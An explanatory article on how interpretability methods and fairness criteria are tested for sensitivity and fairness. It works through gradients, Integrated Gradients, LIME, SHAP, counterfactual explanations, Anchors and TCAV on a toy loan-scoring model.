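# Testing interpretability methods for sensitivity and fairness

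## What does it mean to test an explanation for sensitivity and for fairness?

Interpretability researchers look for ways to show people how a machine learning system produces its outputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to put a system's workings into words or pictures that a person can follow. The field is also called explainable AI, or XAI, and most researchers use the two names interchangeably. Its methods can be wrong, unstable, or worse for some people than for others, so researchers also study how to test them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use a numerical measure of explanation quality.

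A bank might use a computer model to decide which loans to approve. The bank has a list of facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. The model is a mathematical function that turns these features into a prediction, here the probability that the applicant will repay, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. The bank trains the model by fitting the function to its records of past loans. If the trained model is a short list of rules, a loan officer can read it directly, and it is called a white-box model. A large neural network is called a black box because nobody can trace in a usable way why one applicant scored 0.48 and another 0.55, even if the bank has every number inside the network on file.

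An explanation method takes such a model, usually together with one applicant, and describes what drove the output. Often the explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature a number, such as +0.12 for income and −0.30 for debt. People act on these explanations. A refused applicant may spend a year paying off debt because debt headed the list. Explanations also have a legal role in consumer credit. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) points out that regulators justify the adverse action notice, which explains an unfavourable credit decision to the consumer, as a way of preventing discrimination.

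### Why there is no answer key

A bank can in principle check a model's prediction about a borrower by waiting to see whether the borrower repays. No later event shows whether an explanation of that prediction was right, because checking it would require knowing the model's actual reasons. Explanation methods are needed because people can't read those reasons directly.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four explanation methods on a neural network's classification of one person as diabetic. The methods disagreed, with one counting the person's body mass index as evidence for diabetes and another counting it as evidence against. A doctor could not tell from the four explanations alone which to believe.

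Judging an explanation by its plausibility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the explanation of a refusal ranks the applicant's web browser first. The model may really rely on the browser, in which case the explanation has exposed a bad model, or the model may be fine and the explanation method has failed. Dembinsky and colleagues lay out the four combinations of sound or faulty model with sound or faulty explanation, and a person who judges by plausibility reaches the correct conclusion in only one of them. The most dangerous case is a plausible explanation of a flawed model, because people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

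Some researchers test explanations on a model simple enough to read, such as a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They use the weights as a stand-in for the true explanation. Rawal and colleagues object that the weights are the same for every applicant, while an explanation of one decision should depend on the applicant. The usual scores for agreement with the weights are also coarse. Many check only the order and sign of the features, so an explanation gets the same score whether the true weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. And a good score on a linear model doesn't show how the method behaves on the black-box models people want to use it on.

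*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still says that explanations are hard to evaluate because good ground truth is lacking. Most tests therefore check whether an explanation has properties that a correct one should have.

### Two words for four properties

Sensitivity is how much an output changes when the input changes. Fairness is equal treatment of groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not affect how people are treated. Both properties can apply to the model's predictions or to the explanations of those predictions, so there are four things to test.

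| | Sensitivity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | An applicant corrects her monthly income by 10 dollars, and a refusal turns into an approval. | Among applicants who would repay, the bank refuses a larger share of women than of men. |
| Explanations | The same correction leaves the refusal in place, but the main reason in the explanation switches from debt to time in the job. | The explanations match the model's real grounds for most men and for far fewer women. |

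A bank can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, but authors use the same word for different tests. When Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis (2020), in *Explainable AI*, review methods for sensitivity and for fairness, they mean tests of how far a model's predictions move under small deliberate changes and whether those predictions discriminate. In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, "max sensitivity" is the largest change in the explanation within a small distance of the input, and a low value is good. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) uses "sensitivity" for randomisation tests, which alter the data or the model's internal numbers and check whether the explanation changes. A low value there is usually bad. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the word as statisticians do, for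 the share of actual positives that a classifier correctly identifies.

The terminology for the opposite property is just as inconsistent. "Stability", "robustness" and "continuity" all refer to the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" partly because readers confuse the other two with the robustness of the model. Neither extreme sensitivity nor extreme stability is desirable in itself. For example, a method that returned "income" for every applicant would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing.

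"Fairness of explanations" is also ambiguous, because a disparity between explanations can come from the model or from the explanation method. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the explanations count debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other. Popoola and Sheppard treat this as a matter of procedural fairness, which concerns the criteria used to judge people rather than the outcomes. If the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model does, the model weighs the two groups differently and is at fault even though the outcomes are equal. If they are unfaithful, the model may be treating both applicants alike, with the disparity produced by the explanation method. An auditor who sees only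 the explanations can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

### When do predictions count as fair?

Fairness through unawareness, the rule of withholding a protected attribute from the model, fails because other features can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about that attribute. For example, a postcode can reveal a great deal about ethnicity. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the rule too permissive for this reason.

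Leaving a protected attribute out of a model can even create unfair treatment. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the calculation removes the overcharge, because the insurer can then correct for the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving.

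So researchers have proposed criteria that look at what comes out of the model. Write $A$ for the protected attribute, $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval and $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) showed that a decision-maker can satisfy this and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. For example, a bank could approve the creditworthy members of one group and randomly chosen members of the other, at the same rate. The bank could do this without intending any harm, simply because it has few past records for the second group, as Hardt and colleagues note.

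Their alternative, equalized odds, requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

$$r_a(1) = r_b(1) \quad \text{and} \quad r_a(0) = r_b(0)$$

Here $r_g(y)$ is the approval rate in group $g$ among applicants whose true outcome is $y$. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must applicants who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires this only for applicants who would repay.

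Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. A bank with perfect foresight lends to exactly those 130 people, which satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. If the bank instead approves the best 50 applicants from each group, it satisfies parity but violates equalized odds, because people who would repay have a 62.5% chance of a loan in the first group and a 100% chance in the second. More generally, if a share $p$ of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share $t$ of repayers and $f$ of defaulters, the group's overall approval rate is $tp + f(1-p)$. Equalized odds requires the same $t$ and $f$ for both groups, so their overall approval rates are equal only if $(t-f)(p_a-p_b)=0$. When the groups repay at different rates, this means $t=f$, so the bank must approve repayers and defaulters at the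 same rate.

Equalized odds also treats the recorded outcomes as the true ones. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The problem is worse in policing. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. Equalizing error rates against such records leaves their bias in place.

The remaining two criteria concern single people. Individual fairness, from Dwork and colleagues, requires similar treatment for similar individuals:

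$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two applicants, $M(x)$ is the probability of each outcome for applicant $x$, and $D$ is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. What the condition requires therefore depends on $d$, and somebody has to decide which differences between applicants matter for credit. The paper suggests a public measure, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. Its authors concede that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their approach.

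Counterfactual fairness, the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person would have faced the same distribution of predictions had their protected attribute been different:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ is the applicant's actual group, $a'$ is any other group, $x$ is the applicant's remaining features, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction in a world where the applicant belongs to $a'$. $U$ represents unobserved background factors. Calculating $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what influences what. One infers $U$ from what is known about the applicant, sets the group $A$ to $a'$, and then recomputes everything $A$ influences, including features such as income or postcode.

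Many descriptions omit that last step. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), for instance, explains the idea with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while all other attributes stay constant. This is a much weaker test. The insurer who prices by car colour alone would pass it, because changing a driver's race without changing the car leaves the price the same. The insurer fails under the original definition, because changing the driver's race also changes the car's colour and therefore the price.

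Researchers disagree about whether the causal model in counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm also has demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that parity depends only on observed frequencies. For any predictor with parity, an adversary can pick a causal model that fits the data equally well and under which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Silva's point seems decisive for testing. Even on Rosenblatt and Witter's account, the predictor must first be modified, so the bank's equal approval rates do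 not show that a given applicant would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group.

### Evaluation with experts, with lay people and without people

Tests of explanations also differ in who takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation has experts do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, did this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 1,300 card payments from an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. With only the transaction data, the analysts judged 62% of payments correctly and spent about 60 seconds on each one. When they also saw the model's risk score, they took 45 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51%, barely better than guessing. Adding explanations from one of three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter)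 raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. In forward simulation, a volunteer sees an applicant's data and the explanation and predicts the model's output. The third kind, functionally-grounded evaluation, uses only a formula and involves no people. One example is max sensitivity, which *DocXEval* computes by adding small random noise to the input many times, recomputing the explanation each time, and recording the largest change.

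Evaluations get much cheaper from the first kind to the last, but their evidence also gets less direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formulas mainly where experiments with people have already validated what the formulas measure, and that validation is often missing. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task. They then reran the fraud study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of cases, analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and performance was measured by money lost. They also added random and irrelevant explanations as controls. They found no evidence that the real explanations helped. With only three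 analysts at one retailer, the study is weak evidence for a general conclusion, though few studies offer stronger evidence.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 (0.7%) included a human study of any sort. The share is higher among papers that propose a new explanation method. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of about 300 such papers, of which one in seven included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotes.

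## How do the main families of explanation technique work?

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole class of inputs. Methods also differ in the access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to the model and reads the outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model, such as the derivatives of a neural network. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning that developers apply them after training.

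A model with two features is enough to show why the methods disagree. Suppose a bank rates income ($x_1$) and repayment history ($x_2$) from 0 to 1 and multiplies the ratings to get a score:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this function to show that attributions can conflict without any being wrong. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 1. Many methods compare her with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. If the baseline is (0, 0), which scores 0, the methods have to explain a rise of 1.

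### Gradients

The gradient of a model is the list of its partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For the bank's model,

$$\nabla f=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right)=(x_2,\,x_1)$$

so the attribution at (1, 1) is (1, 1). In an image classifier, a single backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel, and developers display the result as a heat map called a saliency map.

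A slope at one point can miss what happened on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though raising $x$ from 0 is what produced the output of 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

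$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the bank's model, the line runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. At each point, the derivative with respect to income is $\alpha$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.5. The same holds for repayment history, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). On a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The attributions always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

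The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), only repayment history changes along the line, and the attribution becomes (0, 1). This attribution is right for a comparison with someone who has the same income but no repayment history, while (0.5, 0.5) is right for a comparison with someone who has neither. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, a feature equal to its baseline gets zero attribution. With an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore can't highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier relies on the ball.

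Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from a different problem, which is that saliency maps look noisy. They found that derivatives can change sharply between two images that a person can't tell apart. SmoothGrad adds random noise to $n$ copies of the input, computes a saliency map $M$ for each copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

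The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the pixel value range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth. On the bank's model, the noise averages out and SmoothGrad gives roughly (1, 1), like the plain gradient.

Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average gradient is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output for each input is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that input. SmoothGrad gets steadier maps by explaining this slightly different model instead of the one in use. If the user averages the gradients' absolute values, as is common with images, the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

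### Removing one feature at a time

A developer who can't see inside the model can set one feature to its baseline value and record how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x)-f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

For images, removal means covering one patch at a time and is called occlusion. In the bank's model, removing either feature lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the attribution is (1, 1). This attribution matches the gradient only because the score is a straight-line function of each feature when the other is fixed, and each feature is 1 away from its baseline. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is (0.5, 0.5) but removal gives (0.25, 0.25).

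Removal credits the two features with 2 points in total, although the score rose by only 1. Neither feature raises the score without the other, so removing either one loses the whole increase, and removal counts that joint effect twice. Integrated Gradients has to divide a fixed total of 1, so it splits the joint effect and credits each feature with 0.5. The applicant needs the removal value of 1 if she wants to know how much her score would drop if her income fell to zero, while an auditor who wants to break the score into parts that add up needs 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and other settings.

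### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. LIME then switches off random sets of parts, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original:

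$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are present, $z$ is the corresponding full input, $g$ is the linear model whose coefficients are the attribution, and $D$ is a distance. $\Omega$ limits the number of parts in the explanation, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly distant samples lose influence.

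The bank's model has four possible patterns of present and absent features. The score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and no linear model fits all four exactly. If $D^2$ is the number of absent features and $g$ has an intercept, fitting each pattern once gives both features a coefficient of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

The attribution is close to 0.5 when the width is very large, as in Integrated Gradients, and close to 1 when the width is very small, as in removal. At $\sigma=1$, it is 0.73. The user can therefore get any attribution between these two extremes by changing a setting that has no obviously correct value.

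Real inputs have too many parts for LIME to try all possible patterns, so it samples some of them, and two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in this fitting process. Sampling is also slow for large models. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds for a collection of 1,000 decision trees but around ten minutes for an image network.

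Even so, LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But the choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, switching patches of a photograph on and off will not reveal that a model calls it "retro" because it is sepia-toned.

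### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a model, imagine the features arriving one at a time and credit each with the change in the output when it arrives. In the bank's model, if income arrives first it adds nothing, and repayment history then adds 1. If repayment history arrives first, income gets the 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5). For $n$ features in the set $N$,

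$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $i$.

Shapley values also have completeness, but they don't always agree with Integrated Gradients. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits everything to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who make this comparison, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

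*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions. Lundberg and Lee proved that for a fixed value function $v$, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the attributions account for the full output, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The drawback is that computing Shapley values exactly requires every combination of features, and 20 features have over a million.

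Kernel SHAP approximates SHAP values using a version of LIME with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the pattern with every feature present and the pattern with none, so the linear model must match the output exactly in both cases. In the bank's model, this forces the intercept to be 0 and the coefficients to sum to 1, which gives (0.5, 0.5) again. TreeSHAP, a version specific to models made of decision trees, computes exact values quickly. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many people to turn these local explanations into a global ranking of features.

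The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be unknown. A model usually can't process an applicant whose income is missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value. The marginal (or interventional) version takes values from the population at large, ignoring what is known about this applicant. The conditional (or observational) version takes them from people who share her known features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

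Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features and $X$ is a random member of the population.

Marginal Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values computed for each baseline in a background data set (*QuadraSHAP*, 2026). Suppose the bank's past applicants are spread equally over (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Using these as baselines for the applicant at (1, 1) gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Their average is (0.375, 0.375), which adds up to 0.75, the difference between her score of 1 and the mean score of 0.25.

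Marginal Shapley values can give a feature no credit when conditional ones give it some. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, in a population where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. At (1, 1), the marginal values are (0.5, 0) and the conditional values are (0.25, 0.25). The conditional version credits $x_2$ because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right, because an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. The usual objection is that the marginal version relies on the model's output for impossible cases, such as (1, 0) in this population, where that output may be meaningless.

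Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model had kept only some of each group of correlated genes and the conditional version spread credit to the others.

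For a refused applicant, the marginal version seems the better choice, since she needs to know what the bank's model uses. Papers disagree on which version is the default. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the marginal version now dominates and that the most common software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. If a report gives "SHAP values" without naming the version, readers therefore can't conclude that the model uses the features credited.

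### Counterfactual explanations

Now take a refused applicant at (0.5, 0.5). She scores 0.25, and the bank approves scores of at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.125, which doesn't tell her how much either would have to improve. A counterfactual explanation does, by describing a similar applicant whom the bank would approve. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds this applicant, $c$, by solving

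$$\arg\min_{c}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\big(f(c)-y\big)^2+d(x,c),\qquad d(x,c)=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $y$ is the target score. The first term keeps the score of $c$ close to the target, and the second keeps $c$ close to the real applicant $x$. In practice, the program raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely feature $k$ varies in the population. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper in a feature that varies a lot.

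If both features vary equally, the nearest approved point is about (0.71, 0.71), because $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. The total change is 0.41, compared with 0.5 for raising income alone to (1, 0.5). But if income varies twice as widely as repayment history, changes in income count half as much, and (1, 0.5) becomes the nearest point. The advice to the applicant would then be to double her income rating and leave her repayment history as it is, although neither she nor the model has changed. This distance does not measure how hard such advice is for people to follow.

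The search can also get stuck at a point that is the best only in its neighbourhood, so the method runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The paper suggests offering the other solutions too, since the nearest one may involve something the applicant can't change.

The method holds all other features constant and needs no causal model, unlike the counterfactual fairness test of Kusner and colleagues. It can therefore produce combinations of feature values that don't occur in reality. The problem is worst for images, where much the same search produces adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the classification. Such counterfactuals are close to the original but useless as explanations.

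### Rules and concepts

Anchors is a method that explains a prediction with a rule, such as "income rating of 1 and repayment rating of 1", that is enough to keep the prediction the same. The precision of a rule is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction as $x$, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the explanation as the rule that covers $x$ and solves

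$$\max_{r}\ \mathrm{coverage}(r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\mathrm{precision}(r)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\tau$ is the required precision and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. The risk arises because the program estimates precision from random samples. An early version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule with high precision. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text still prefers short rules as a substitute for high coverage, which is expensive to compute.

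Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) asks why the bank approved her. If each feature in the samples is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, the rule "income is 1" has a precision of only 50%, so the anchor must include both features, and its coverage is 25%. If the two features are always equal in the samples, "income is 1" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%, and the explanation leaves out repayment history. Like SHAP, Anchors depends on how correlated features are sampled.

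Single features are often too small to mean much, as with the pixels of an image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore developed TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a whole class of predictions, such as "zebra". The user collects example images of stripes (30 can be enough) and a set of random images. A program runs both sets through the network, records the internal activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the stripes. For each zebra image $x$ in the set $X_k$, TCAV then calculates how the zebra score $h$ changes as the activations $a(x)$ move in that direction:

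$$S_C(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S_C(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.9 means that moving towards stripes raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra images. The explanation is global because it covers the whole class.

The score depends only on the sign of $S_C(x)$, so it can be fragile. If we treat the bank's two features as activations, a concept that goes with higher income and a weaker repayment history could have the vector (0.8, −0.6) or (0.6, −0.8). At (1, 1), where the gradient is (1, 1), the first vector gives +0.2 and the second gives −0.2. A modest change in the example images could turn one vector into the other. Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images and reject concepts whose average score is not significantly different from 0.5.

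In a concept bottleneck model, the developers build the concepts in from the start. The prediction is $\hat{y}=h(g(x))$, where $g$ estimates the concepts from the raw input and $h$ uses only those estimates. A bank could train $g$ to rate income security and payment discipline from account statements, and $h$ could then multiply the ratings. The user can see which concept values led to the decision, but $g$ may still be a black box. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that building in explanations like this can reduce accuracy.

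### White-box models

White-box models need no separate explanation method. One kind is the additive model, in which each feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of their heights. Adding pairwise terms lets two features act together:

$$F(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The curves show how the model behaves overall, and their heights at one applicant's values explain its prediction for her. Without pairwise terms, the best additive approximation to the bank's score at the four corners is $-0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, which is off by 0.25 at every corner. A single pairwise term, $f_{12}=x_1x_2$, makes the model exact.

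Even a model that is fully readable can have more than one explanation. The bank's score is also equal to

$$-0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2+(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$$

For the applicant at (1, 1), the short form assigns the whole score to the pair. The longer form assigns 0.5 to each feature and 0.25 to the pair, with a constant of −0.25. Both forms describe the same model exactly, so developers need a convention for separating individual effects from joint ones. Correlation also makes it difficult to divide the weight between features. If income and repayment history nearly always rise together, models that put most of the weight on either one can fit the records about equally well, and retraining on slightly different records may shift the weight between them.

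### Comparing the families

A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can also explain its own answer or another model's prediction in prose. It writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words, so no formula links the explanation to the computation behind the prediction.

In the table, "queries" means feeding inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

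| Method | Access to the model | Local or global | Random or deterministic | Design choice most likely to affect stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives | Local | Deterministic | Use of the slope at a single point |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives | Local | Random | Noise level and number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | Local | Deterministic | Baseline |
| Removing one feature | Queries | Local | Deterministic if the replacement is fixed | Replacement value |
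| LIME | Queries | Local | Random | Width $\sigma$ and number of samples |
| SHAP | Queries; tree structure for TreeSHAP | Local; global when averaged | Random if sampled, deterministic if exact | How absent features are filled in |
| Counterfactual explanation | Queries, usually with derivatives | Local | Random if the starting points are random | Distance measure |
| Anchors | Queries | Local | Random | Distribution of the samples |
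| TCAV | Activations and derivatives | Global | Random | Example images for the concept |
| Concept bottleneck model | Built into the model | Both | Deterministic after training | Choice and labelling of concepts |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | Full model | Both | Deterministic after training | Treatment of correlated features and joint effects |
| Explanation by a language model | Queries in text | Usually local | Usually random | Wording of the request |

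## When should an explanation change, and how is that tested?

If a feature affects a prediction, an explanation of the prediction should give that feature some credit, and a different model should usually get a different explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues stated part of this requirement as axioms and designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy them. They preferred axioms to experiments because they could not think of an experiment that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model and side effects of altering the data.

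### The sensitivity axioms

Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Sensitivity(b) requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the output never depends on.

The plain gradient violates Sensitivity(a) for the function from the previous section that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat:

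$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

At $x=2$, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients gives $x$ full credit, because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second:

$$\mathrm{IG}(2)=(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2\left(\int_0^{1/2}1\,d\alpha+\int_{1/2}^{1}0\,d\alpha\right)=1$$

Conditional Shapley values violate Sensitivity(b). In the example from Janzing and colleagues, a feature that the model ignored got 0.25.

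Completeness, the rule that attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature has to account for the whole difference in output. But a bad explanation can easily satisfy completeness. For the bank's model $f=x_1x_2$ and the applicant at (1, 1), the attributions (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) both add up to the required 1.

### Sensitivity-n

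Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended completeness to smaller groups of features. An attribution $\phi$ satisfies their criterion, Sensitivity-n, if for every group $S$ of $n$ features

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with the features in }S\text{ set to the baseline})$$

Completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. Removing one feature at a time satisfies the criterion for $n=1$ by construction.

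For the applicant at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires the attribution (1, 1). Removing both also lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the two numbers to add up to 1. No attribution can meet both requirements, because one number per feature cannot represent a joint effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

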